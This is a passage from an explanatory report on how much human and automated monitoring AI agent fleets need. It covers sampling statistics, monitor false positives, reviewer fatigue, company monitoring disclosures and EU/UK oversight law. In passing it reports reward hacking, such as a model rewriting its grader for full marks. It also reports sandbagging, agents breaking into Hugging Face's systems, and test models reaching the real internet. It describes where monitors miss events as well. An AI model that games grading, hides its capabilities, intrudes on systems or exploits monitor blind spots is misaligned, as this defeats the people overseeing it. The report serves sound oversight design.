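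The rule assumes that the observer notices every event. A reviewer who notices only a share p reports an event in a watched session with probability q × p, so the upper limit becomes

q ≈ 3 / (n × p)

Vets make the same correction for imperfect tests. With a test that detects 80 percent of cases, they would by the formula need to test 3 / (0.035 × 0.8) = 107 herds to show that fewer than 3.5 percent of cattle herds have lumpy skin disease. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* gives 106. The test had detected only 59 percent of cases in an early field study in Bulgaria, and at that rate they would need to test 145 herds.

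Fleet B's reviewers watch 100 sessions a week. If they find nothing bad, the company can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than 3 / (100 × 0.6) = 5 percent of sessions are bad, which allows for up to about 1,700 bad sessions that week. The 0.6 corrects for events the reviewers miss. Without it, the limit would be 3 percent, or about 1,000 sessions.

| Fleet | Sessions watched per week | Upper limit if reviewers find nothing | Bad sessions per week at that limit | Weeks without a find to support a rate below 0.1% |
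|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 25% | 100 | 250 |
| B | 100 | 5% | 1,680 | 50 |
| C | 1,000 | 0.5% | 25,200 | 5 |

To support a rate below 0.1 percent, reviewers must watch 3 / (0.001 × 0.6) = 5,000 sessions and find nothing. This would cost $280,000 to $820,000 at the earlier estimates of $56 to $164 per recorded hour.

Even watching every session would leave some doubt. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, which covers ways to show that animals are free of disease, explains that certainty requires testing every animal with a perfect test. If reviewers watched all 33,600 of fleet B's sessions and found nothing, there could still be three bad ones. With a 40 percent chance of missing each bad session, the chance of missing all three is 0.4³, or 6.4 percent.

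The 5 percent limit is also a poor estimate of the actual rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, warn that a cautious upper limit can have the opposite effect in a later calculation. If fleet B's manager put 5 percent into the catch formula, the reviewers would seem to have a 95 percent chance of catching a bad session each week. At the assumed rate of 0.1 percent, the chance is 6 percent.

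Winkler and his co-authors prefer to combine the sample with what people already know. In an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, none of 167 patients reacted badly to a new dye for medical imaging, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 percent on the reaction rate. Doctors knew that the old dye caused reactions in 0.15 percent of patients. Assuming that the new dye was probably similar, Winkler and his co-authors get a limit of 0.11 percent. A company that had measured an earlier version of its agent could do the same, but most of the reduction in the limit would come from assuming that the new version behaves like the old one.

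### Methods from auditing and inspection

Auditors use discovery sampling to look for errors or fraud they expect to be very rare. They choose a confidence level and the lowest error rate they would find unacceptable, and calculate a sample size from these. If the sample contains no errors, they assume the true rate is below the unacceptable one, according to AccountingTools' *Discovery sampling definition*.

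The number of sessions reviewers need to watch also depends on how many the fleet runs, but often only slightly. Fleet C runs 150 times as many sessions a week as fleet B, yet to support a rate below 0.1 percent, reviewers who noticed everything would need to watch about 2,990 of fleet C's weekly sessions, compared with about 2,870 of fleet B's.

Auditing standards separate the risk of choosing an unlucky sample from the risk of misjudging what is in it. The Australian standard-setter AUASB calls the second "non-sampling risk". For example, a reviewer may watch a bad session and miss the event. Dividing by p allows for this.

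Some auditors start with a small probe sample. Haney describes checking 30 payment claims and taking a full sample only if the share with overpayments exceeds a threshold such as 5 percent. This would work badly for agents' sessions. If 10 percent of sessions were bad and reviewers had a 60 percent chance of catching each bad one, there would be about a 46 percent chance that they reported no more than one session in a probe of 30. The reported share would then be below 5 percent, and the company would stop looking.

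In acceptance sampling, a buyer inspects part of a shipment and accepts all of it if the inspected part has no more than a set number of defects. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes a similar method for testing animals, in which that number can be above zero. The table shows three such rules for concluding with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 0.1 percent of sessions are bad.

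| Most events reviewers may report | Sessions to watch | Chance of passing if 0.05% are bad | Chance of passing if 0.01% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 7,900 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 10,500 | 39% | 97% |

A fleet with half the permitted rate would usually fail the test that allows no events, so failing doesn't show that the rate is too high. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross-border pathogens* makes this point about disease testing, where one positive result doesn't show that an infection is more common than the chosen threshold.

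The company has to choose the rule before it starts. If it restarted the count after every reported event, it could eventually get 5,000 sessions in a row without a reported event even if the true rate were above 0.1 percent. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper limit that stays valid however often the company checks it, but for a different quantity, the chance that the next session contains a kind of failure nobody has seen before.

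The researchers tested the method on about 5,000 real sessions by programming agents. An AI model had identified failures in these sessions, and the researchers grouped them into 538 kinds. Assuming the model's labels were correct, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to bring the limit below 10 percent. Fleet B's reviewers would need 30 weeks to watch that many, and they would have to watch more if they missed some of the failures.

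### Choosing sessions at random or by risk

A simple random sample gives every session the same chance of review. A company can instead review more of the tasks it considers risky. EFSA's *Update of general guidelines for statistically sound and risk-based surveys* (2025), guidance from the EU's food safety agency on looking for plant pests, says risk-based surveys use resources more efficiently but require knowing what raises the risk.

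Suppose a tenth of fleet B's sessions involve payments or customer data, and that tenth includes 80 percent of the bad sessions. The reviewers still watch 100 sessions a week.

| Risky sessions watched | Other sessions watched | Chance of catching at least one bad session in a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (as in a random sample) | 90 | 6% |
| 50 | 50 | 22% |
| 80 | 20 | 32% |
| 100 | 0 | 38% |

Watching only the tasks the company considers risky gives the best chance of catching a bad session if the company is right about the risk. But if those tasks contain only 2 percent of the bad sessions, the chance falls to 1.2 percent, while splitting the watching evenly still gives about 4 percent.

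Reviewers must adjust the results from a weighted sample to estimate how common bad sessions are. Li and colleagues multiply each finding by its task type's share of the fleet and divide by that type's share of the sample. If risky tasks make up 10 percent of the fleet and half the sample, a bad session among them counts as 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2 of a session, and one among the other tasks counts as 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8. If reviewers report two bad sessions out of 100, both from risky tasks, the estimated rate is 0.4 percent, or 0.67 percent after allowing for missed events. Without the adjustment, the figures would be 2 and 3.3 percent.

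Weighting also weakens what the company can conclude from finding no problems. Finding none in 50 ordinary sessions supports only the claim that fewer than 10 percent of ordinary tasks go wrong. Those tasks make up 90 percent of the fleet, so the upper limit for the whole fleet is 9 percent instead of 5. The company can claim the 5 percent limit only if it can justify assuming that risky tasks go wrong at least as often as ordinary ones.

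### Whole sessions or short clips

Fleet B's reviewers could watch 600 ten-minute clips, each from a different session, in the time they need to watch 100 whole sessions. Whether they would catch more events depends on how much of a session they must see to recognise one. The table assumes that each clip is chosen at random from its session, and that reviewers detect the event with probability 0.6 whenever the clip contains all the evidence.

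| What the reviewer must see | Expected catches per week, whole sessions | Expected catches per week, clips |
|---|---|---|
| Something visible throughout the session | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| One brief moment | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Two moments six minutes apart | 0.06 | 0.024 |
| Two moments ten minutes apart or more | 0.06 | 0 |

For the same total viewing time, clips are much better than whole recordings at catching an event that stays visible, such as an agent working in the wrong customer's account. They are no better at catching a brief event, and they are worse when the reviewer has to connect separate moments. If a clip lasts L minutes and the moments are d minutes apart, only (L − d) ÷ L of the clips that include the first moment also include the second.

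A short clip can easily miss harm that builds up over many steps. An agent might add a new supplier at the start of a session, then change the supplier's bank details, and pay it 40 minutes after adding it. Each step could look like normal work. Another agent might copy 300 customer records one at a time, and a ten-minute clip would show about 50 of them.

Reviewers would understand a clip better if they read the instructions and the earlier part of the log. If this took five minutes per clip, they would get through about 430 clips instead of 600, and they would expect to catch 0.043 brief events a week instead of 0.06.

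Clips from the start of each session are an especially poor sample if problems develop later. In *R2A-Sales* (2026), a test of AI sales agents, software identified failures in 8,815 unsafe conversations. Only 16 percent of these had a failure in the first two turns, and 73 percent had their first failure in the third or fourth. A reviewer who watched only the first two turns would have missed at least 84 percent of the unsafe conversations.

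A company that counts clips as whole sessions will also underestimate how common an event could be. A ten-minute clip from an hour-long session has a one-in-six chance of including a brief event, so the probability that a reviewer notices the event falls from 0.6 to 0.1. If reviewers find nothing in 600 clips, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 / (600 × 0.1) = 5 percent of sessions, the same as for 100 whole sessions. Counting the clips as whole sessions would give 3 / (600 × 0.6) = 0.8 percent, which is too low.

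### When the assumptions fail

The formulas apply only if the company chooses sessions at random. If reviewers watch only sessions from a 40-hour working week, they choose from less than a quarter of what fleet B runs, and the result doesn't apply to nights and weekends. It also doesn't apply to sessions that the software failed to record.

They also assume that sessions are independent. Ten sessions from each of ten agents tell a company less than 100 from across the fleet if sessions by the same agent tend to go wrong together. Veterinary researchers allow for such similarity within herds with the design effect

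D = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ

where b is the number of animals from each herd and ρ measures how similar they are, from 0 to 1. With ten sessions per agent and ρ at 0.2, D is 2.8, so 100 sessions are worth about 36 independent ones. If reviewers find nothing, the limit is then about 14 percent instead of 5.

Choosing sessions at random from the whole fleet avoids that problem, but the rate of bad sessions can still change over time. Suppose all of fleet B's bad sessions for a year, about 1,750, occur in one week after a faulty update. The reviewers have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one that week, but they could not have predicted the change from finding none in the weeks before. Li and colleagues note that if a rate can change arbitrarily, past observations cannot be used to predict the next one. Fleet B's 50-week test is therefore informative only if its agents, instructions and tasks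 stay much the same for almost a year.

The detection probability, p, can change too. People miss more when targets are rare, so p may be lower at the low rates the company hopes to confirm. If p is 0.4 instead of 0.6, the company needs to watch 7,500 sessions instead of 5,000 to support a rate below 0.1 percent.

Reviewers may also never recognise some kinds of event. If they notice every event of the other kinds, and those make up 60 percent of all events, the average p is 0.6. But 5,000 sessions without a find still put no upper limit on how often the unrecognised kinds occur. For those kinds p is zero, so 3 / (n × p) has no finite value, however large n is.

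An agent could pay a forged invoice that looks genuine, or delete a file without the deletion being recorded. People reading the agent's records could miss both, so the company would have to check in other ways, for example by confirming invoices with suppliers or comparing its files with a backup.

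## How automatic filtering changes the amount people must watch

A monitor is an automatic system, usually an AI model, that checks sessions and flags some for people to review. It can read a session's log much faster than a person can watch the recording, so a company can check far more sessions with a monitor than with staff. The reviewers' workload then depends on how many sessions the monitor flags. When bad sessions are rare, nearly all flags are false alarms.

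### How many sessions a monitor flags

The number of flags depends on the share of sessions that are bad (q), the share of bad sessions that the monitor flags, or catch rate (c), and the share of harmless sessions that it flags, or false-positive rate (a). Out of S sessions, the monitor flags

flags = S × q × c + S × (1 − q) × a

Fleet B runs 33,600 one-hour sessions a week. If 0.1 percent are bad, that makes 34 bad sessions and 33,566 harmless ones. If the monitor catches 80 percent of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones, it flags 27 bad sessions and 1,678 harmless ones. Of those 1,705 flagged sessions, only one in 63 is bad.

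Fleet B has five reviewers, who each get through 20 hours of recordings a week. At that rate, watching every flagged session in full would take 85 reviewers. Spending only five minutes on each flag, including notes, would take 142 hours a week, or about six reviewers.

| False-positive rate | Flags per week | Share of flags that are bad sessions | Reviewers needed, whole sessions | Reviewers needed, five minutes per flag |
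|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,705 | 1.6% | 85 | 5.7 |
| 2% | 698 | 3.9% | 35 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 363 | 7.4% | 18 | 1.2 |
| 0.2% | 94 | 29% | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.1% | 60 | 44% | 3.0 | 0.2 |

Five reviewers can watch 100 whole sessions a week. If 27 of those are bad, the other 73 can be false alarms, which allows a false-positive rate of about 0.2 percent.

The number of bad sessions hardly affects the workload. At a 5 percent false-positive rate, fleet B's monitor would flag 1,682 sessions a week if 0.01 percent were bad and 1,932 if 1 percent were. A manager who tracked only the number of flags would see it rise by 15 percent when bad sessions rose a hundredfold.

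Serious events can be much rarer than 0.1 percent. In July 2026, Anthropic searched transcripts of its cybersecurity tests for cases in which a model had reached the real internet. It reported three incidents of unauthorised access to real systems. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote that Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs, or about 47,000 for each incident. At that rate, fleet B's monitor would raise about 2,900 false alarms for every bad session it caught. The office also asked whether Anthropic could confirm that there were no other incidents.

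### What reviewers gain from the flags

Even when reviewers can't watch every flagged session, they will catch many more bad sessions by sampling from the flagged ones than from the whole fleet. If fleet B's reviewers watch 100 of the 1,705 flagged sessions, they will watch 1.6 bad ones on average and notice about one a week, compared with one every 17 weeks without the monitor.

The improvement equals the catch rate divided by the share of sessions flagged, here 0.8 ÷ 0.051, or about 16. It stops growing once reviewers can watch every flagged session. Effective coverage is then c × p = 0.8 × 0.6 = 48 percent, and hiring more reviewers raises it only if they watch sessions a second time or watch unflagged ones.

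| Fleet | Flags per week | Reviewers needed to watch them whole | Effective coverage without a monitor | Effective coverage with a monitor and current staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 | 3% | 47% |
| B | 1,705 | 85 | 0.18% | 2.8% |
| C | 255,780 | 12,789 | 0.012% | 0.19% |

If the monitor has a false-positive rate of 5 percent, Fleet A's single reviewer can watch almost every flagged session. Fleet C's 50 reviewers could not keep up even if the monitor never raised a false alarm, because watching the 4,032 bad sessions each week would take 202 people.

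Filtering also lowers the cost of finding each bad session. Finding one by random viewing costs $93,000 to $273,000, based on the earlier estimates of $56 to $164 per recorded hour. Finding one by watching flagged sessions costs $5,900 to $17,000 at a 5 percent false-positive rate, and less than $1,000 at 0.2 percent. These figures exclude the cost of running the monitor.

The detection probability may rise too, because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common, and a flag can tell the reviewer what to look for. But at a 5 percent false-positive rate, a reviewer who dismissed every flag would be right 98 percent of the time. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar problem with the simulated tasks Anthropic trains its models on. Monitors flagged some of these tasks as flawed, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags as false positives,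 so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

### Whether five minutes is enough

Spending five minutes on each flag works only if the evidence is close to the flagged moment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined where errors began in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The median error occurred 18 percent of the way through the run, and the median gap between an error and its visible symptom was 67 percent of the run. In a one-hour session, that would put the error at about minute 11 and the symptom about 40 minutes later. A reviewer who watched a five-minute clip of the symptom would see that something had gone wrong but not why.

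The same study gives a reason to expect monitors to work. In 72 percent of the failed runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. A separate monitor reading the log could have used that evidence. However, Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate the runs and excluded the longest logs.

A monitor could help by listing the earlier steps that led to a flag. The reviewer would then watch two or three short clips instead of one. At 15 minutes per flag, fleet B would need 17 reviewers instead of six.

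### Adding a second filter

A company can also run the flagged sessions through a second filter before people see them. If that filter keeps 90 percent of the bad sessions the first one flagged and 5 percent of the false alarms, Fleet B's 1,705 flagged sessions fall to 108, of which 24 are bad. Watching all 108 in full takes 5.4 reviewers instead of 85.

Adding the second filter lowers the share of bad sessions caught from 80 percent to 72 percent (0.8 × 0.9), because it keeps only 90 percent of the bad sessions that the first filter catches. If it kept only half, the share would fall to 40 percent, and a company that published only the first filter's result would be reporting twice the true figure.

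*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a summary by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag test transcripts containing harmful actions, but not how many of those transcripts reach a person. GovAI recommends that companies report that share, and how many of the cases that reach reviewers are escalated.

Anthropic's retrospective search of its contractors' chats with Claude, from a period when some biological-safety filters were off, shows how much filtering can reduce the reading. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, another Claude model checked every message the contractors had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Excluding the 757 that came from Anthropic's own teams, and then some others, left 62. One person could read 62 chats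 in a few days, but 62 hour-long agent sessions would take three weeks.

### How accurate AI auditors are

The best recent test of the rates assumed for fleet B is in Hall and Thompson's *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026). They took agents' transcripts in which METR's human reviewers had labelled misbehaviour and asked AI models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to find the same cases.

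At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on a task to get a better score. In one case, every auditor flagged OpenAI's o3 model for changing the function that graded its work so that it always received full marks. These strongest auditors caught about 80 percent of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. Fleet B's assumed monitor therefore performs about as well as they did on sandbagging.

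The results might not carry over to a company's own agents. Most of the sandbagging cases were artificial, because someone had told the model to sabotage the task and then removed the instruction from its recorded reasoning. The false-positive rate also depends on what the harmless sessions look like, and agents paying invoices will produce different false alarms from agents solving programming tests.

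Hall and Thompson found that catching more of the misbehaviour meant accepting more false alarms. They conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not a feasible way to catch nearly every case. The first part of that conclusion holds best for behaviour that isn't rare. Rearranging the flag formula gives an estimate of the share of bad sessions:

q = (share flagged − a) ÷ (c − a)

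If 10 percent of sessions are bad, the monitor flags 12.5 percent. A company that believes the false-positive rate is 4.9 percent when it is 5 will estimate that 10.1 percent of sessions are bad, which is close enough. But if only 0.1 percent are bad, the monitor flags 5.075 percent, and the same mistake produces an estimate of 0.23 percent, more than twice the true rate. If the company believes the false-positive rate is 5.1 percent, the estimate is below zero. So when bad sessions are rare, people still have to look at the flagged sessions to learn how many are bad.

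### Choosing cases by the agent's confidence

A company can also use the agent's own confidence in its work to choose what people check. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this with 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence. An oversight policy then determined which verdicts to accept and which to send to a clinician.

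The method, called READY, looks for the cheapest policy whose results meet a reliability target:

minimise cost, subject to reliability ≥ target

It then keeps that policy unchanged and tests it on new cases. Two systems that were almost equally accurate on their own needed very different amounts of human review to reach a target of 76 percent.

| System | Correct without review | Share of cases people must review |
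|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% |

The workload depends on how well the policy separates wrong verdicts from right ones. If the same shares applied to fleet B's sessions, the first system would need 659 reviewers and the second 497. A company that compared only the two systems' accuracy would have no reason to expect this difference of 162 reviewers.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that a clinician gets a case right 90 percent of the time, rather than measuring real reviewers. Their target also concerns ordinary mistakes, which affected more than a quarter of the verdicts. An agent's confidence is probably much less useful for finding rare events such as manipulation by a web page, because an agent that follows a hidden instruction may be just as confident as one doing its proper task.

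### When more flags make review worse

The calculations so far have treated a reviewer as equally reliable however many cases arrive. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who becomes less reliable as the load grows. A coding agent proposes actions, and an automatic guard gives each one a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the rest wait for a person's approval.

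In the simulation, the chance that the reviewer judges a dangerous action correctly after k earlier reviews is

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, k − K))

where K is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With K at 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes at first, is right 60 percent of the time after 45 reviews, and falls to the minimum of 20 percent after 65.

Turan ran this on 125 actions he labelled himself. If the guard sends the reviewer few actions, it lets dangerous ones through, but if it sends many, the reviewer gets tired and approves them.

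| Reviews before tiring (K) | Best share to send | Dangerous actions that get through at the best share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything was worse than sending 64 to 72 percent at all three capacities. But Turan says he assumed the fatigue curve and did not fit it to data from people, and the result follows from that assumption. If the reviewer's reliability stayed constant, each extra review could only reduce the number of dangerous actions that got through, so sending everything would be safest. The breast-screening experts in England, whose detection of cancer held up over 200 cases, were closer to constant reliability than to Turan's curve.

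The best shares are also high because a person should approve or block about two-thirds of his actions. In a fleet where one session in 1,000 is bad, a tiring reviewer would do best with a much smaller share. Fatigue also matters less for recordings than for approvals, because a recording can wait until the next day, while an agent can't continue until someone approves its action.

Turan's labels raise another problem with measuring a false-positive rate. He had an AI model judge the 125 actions in the roles of three reviewers. The cautious one called 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. If real reviewers differ as much, the same flag will be a false alarm to one person and a correct warning to another, so a company has to define reportable events in writing before it counts errors.

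### What AI companies report about their own monitoring

Anthropic has published the most detail on this filtering. According to its *Sabotage Risk Report* from February 2026, a monitor ran on at least 10 percent of the code edits and typed commands that Claude made for more than 90 percent of employees. The monitor raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model removed common false alarms and summarised the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

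In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave separate figures for two monitors. One reads only what the agent writes, including its reasoning. The other also reads the prompt, which contains the earlier steps of the session.

| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with reasoning, from the most common agent programs | Output only | 100% |
| Outputs with reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
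| Steps with actions, from the most common agent programs | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All traffic, in addition | Prompt and output | 0.02% |

Checking 25 percent of steps can cover much more than 25 percent of sessions. If a session has ten steps and the monitor checks each with probability 0.25, the chance that it checks at least one is 1 − 0.75^10, or 94 percent. When it checks a step, it also reads the earlier ones.

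However, the more steps a session has, the more likely a monitor is to flag it by mistake. Anthropic's output monitor flagged 1.2 percent of the traffic it checked. If that rate applied to each step independently, at least one flag would appear in 11 percent of ten-step sessions and 94 percent of one-hour sessions at GPT-6 Astra's rate of 236 steps an hour. To flag only 0.2 percent of those one-hour sessions by mistake, the monitor could raise no more than one false alarm in about 118,000 steps. In practice, false alarms probably cluster in certain sessions, so fewer sessions would be flagged, but a company should still measure the false-positive rate per session rather than per step.

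According to Anthropic, people read about 50 transcripts a week in April. The company described its monitoring again in an appendix to its August *Risk Report* (2026). A blog post about that report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the same percentages and the same figure of about 50 transcripts a week read by people. According to the post, roughly half of the text from common agent programs passes through the monitor that reads prompts. At the end of August, Anthropic extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

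Between February and September, the number of weekly flags rose from about 10,000 to the roughly 100,000 that Mint reported, while the number of cases that people read rose from 20 to 50. The share of flags that reached a person fell from one in 500 to one in 2,000. The two counts may be based on different definitions of a flag, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

OpenAI has said its software monitors 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes. A flagged case may then wait for a person to review it, and the wait in most human queues is much longer. OpenAI also reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. As far as GovAI knows, no other AI company has published information about this kind of monitoring.

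Outsiders have had little chance to check these figures. METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they relied only on the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, although METR states that Anthropic made no redactions.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from text, such as programs, commands and written reasoning. A monitor for computer-use agents would often have to judge screenshots as well. It could read typed words in the action log, but to find a wrong account number it might have to compare an invoice on the screen with a payment form. None of these tests measured how well a monitor does that, so fleet B's catch rate and false-positive rate could both be worse than the assumed values.

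### METR's investigation of a thousand transcripts

Investigators face the same problem after an incident. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR investigated how it happened. Hall and Thompson report that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, and about 1.2 million file fragments on a message board.

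If each transcript had 1 million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and 65,000 hours to read them all. One person reviewing for 25 hours a week would take 50 years. METR used AI agents to do most of the reading and spent about $400,000 on them, or roughly $300 per transcript. It had to ask OpenAI to raise the limit on how much text the agents could process from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

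When METR published its findings, it warned that the analysis agents were often unreliable and might have made errors that nobody caught. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. A bias like this can affect every transcript the model reads. Human readers might also adopt the agent's point of view, but they would not all do it in the same way.

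METR's team knew that an attack had taken place and could look for evidence of how it happened. A monitor on ordinary sessions usually has no known attack to investigate.

### Checking the sessions that nobody flagged

With a filter whose false-positive rate is 0.2 percent, fleet B's five reviewers would notice about 16 bad sessions a week instead of one every 17 weeks, or about 270 times as many. Hiring more reviewers or speeding up viewing could not realistically produce that increase.

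But if reviewers watch only flagged sessions, and the monitor never flags sessions in which an agent enters a wrong digit, effective coverage for wrong digits is zero, compared with 0.18 percent when reviewers choose sessions at random. The company would be unlikely to notice this gap, because its reviewers would be busy and would regularly find other kinds of events.

A company can plant sessions containing known events to test whether its monitor catches the kinds of events the company has thought of. If the monitor flags 40 of 50 planted sessions, its estimated catch rate is 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 67 to 89 percent. To find other kinds of events, people need to watch a random sample of the unflagged sessions.

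Anthropic's researchers did something similar, spending tens of hours reading transcripts as part of monitoring its models' training and scoring some tests. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts at random or by other methods that did not depend on the AI's scores, and did not see many important cases that the AI had missed. If 20 of those hours went to randomly chosen transcripts at ten minutes each, the researchers would have read 120 of them. Finding nothing in those 120 would support only the claim that the AI had missed bad behaviour in fewer than about 4 percent of transcripts, assuming a reader has a 60 percent chance of noticing bad behaviour when it is present.

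Fleet B's reviewers, who can watch 100 sessions a week, could set aside 20 of those for this check. If the filter's false-positive rate is 0.2 percent, they could still watch 80 of the 94 flagged sessions and would notice about 14 bad ones a week instead of 16.

Watching 20 unflagged sessions a week is enough to reveal a large gap in what the monitor catches. If 1 percent of unflagged sessions contained an error that the monitor didn't recognise, the reviewers would have a 79 percent chance of noticing at least one within 13 weeks. But 20 sessions a week are far too few to confirm that the monitor catches 80 percent of bad sessions, which at fleet B's assumed rates would mean missing about seven a week. Even if the reviewers watched 1,040 unflagged sessions over a year and found nothing, the monitor could still be missing about 160 bad sessions a week. Ruling out more than seven would take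 about 24,000 sessions, or 23 years at this pace.

Finding a bad session would be more useful. One in the year's 1,040 would suggest that the monitor misses about 50 a week, though the true number could be anywhere from one to nearly 300. The company would also learn from the recording what kind of event the monitor had missed. It could then change the monitor and rerun it on all the recordings it still had, without anyone watching them.

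## When watching recordings stops being meaningful oversight

Fleet B's five reviewers watch 100 of its 33,600 weekly sessions. Whether that counts as oversight depends on what oversight is supposed to achieve. Lawmakers, regulators and researchers have set conditions for "effective" or "meaningful" oversight. Most concern the reviewer's knowledge, authority and attention, and very few concern how much the reviewer has to see.

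### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has its strictest rules for systems it classes as high-risk. According to *Article 14*, the European Commission's online copy of the rule for developers, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. They must understand what it can and cannot do, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), and be able to override the system or stop it safely.

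The European Commission's *Article 26* requires companies that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Companies must also keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend the system if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

The only number in Article 14 is the requirement that two people separately confirm a match by a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Neither article sets a minimum review time, a share of activity that people must watch or a share of errors they must notice. Oversight measures only have to be "commensurate" with the system's risks, autonomy and context. If fleet B's company kept its recordings for six months, it would have about 870,000 hours, of which its reviewers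 would have watched 2,600.

These rules don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the delay covers the parts of the Act that contain both articles. According to the National Law Review, the date for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit assessment and law enforcement moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that high-risk systems on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes substantially. An agent that screens job applications would probably be high-risk, but one that pays invoices probably would not.

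### What data-protection regulators call meaningful

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as refusing a loan. In 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, published guidelines on such decisions. A company can't avoid the restriction by having an employee rubber-stamp what the computer proposes, according to *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and has to assess all the relevant data (Hunton Andrews Kurth, *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*).

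The UK's privacy regulator, the ICO, gave similar advice in 2019, adding that reviewers must weigh up and interpret a recommendation, not apply it routinely. Under *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the UK's rules for police and other law enforcement bodies, a decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. That wording took full effect in February 2026. A few months later, the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reported evidence that organisations apply the idea inconsistently.

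The guidance sets no minimum time or percentage, but it applies to each decision separately, so a company can't satisfy it by sampling. If fleet B's agents made one loan decision per session and people reviewed 100 of them, the other 33,500 would still be solely automated. The 100 would also be solely automated unless the reviewers could change them in time. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* tells employers that a person must be able to influence a decision before it takes effect. Watching the recording the next day is too late unless the company holds the decision until then.

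If a person spent ten minutes on every decision, fleet B would need 224 reviewers. EU and UK law allow some fully automated decisions, provided the person affected can ask for a human to intervene. If 2 percent of applicants asked, fleet B would have 112 hours of review a week, which five people could handle. Fleet C would have 16,800 hours a week and would need 672 reviewers instead of 50.

Regulators are still working out how these ideas apply to agents. On 8 October 2026 the ICO asked organisations for evidence, and it plans a statutory code of practice. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO expects companies to choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately and to require approvals in proportion to the risk. It also suggests registering an owner for each agent. If the reviewers were the owners, each would be responsible for 10 agents in fleet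 A, 40 in fleet B and 600 in fleet C.

### Conditions from research, and a warning

Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, combine law, psychology and philosophy to identify what a person needs to oversee an AI system. The overseer needs enough power to change the system's actions or their effects, and enough knowledge of the system and the situation. They also need self-control, which tiredness or boredom can weaken, and intentions that fit the role.

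A person reviewing a finished session may be knowledgeable, alert and conscientious, but can do little about that session. How much they can affect later sessions depends on how quickly they find a problem and whether the company lets them act.

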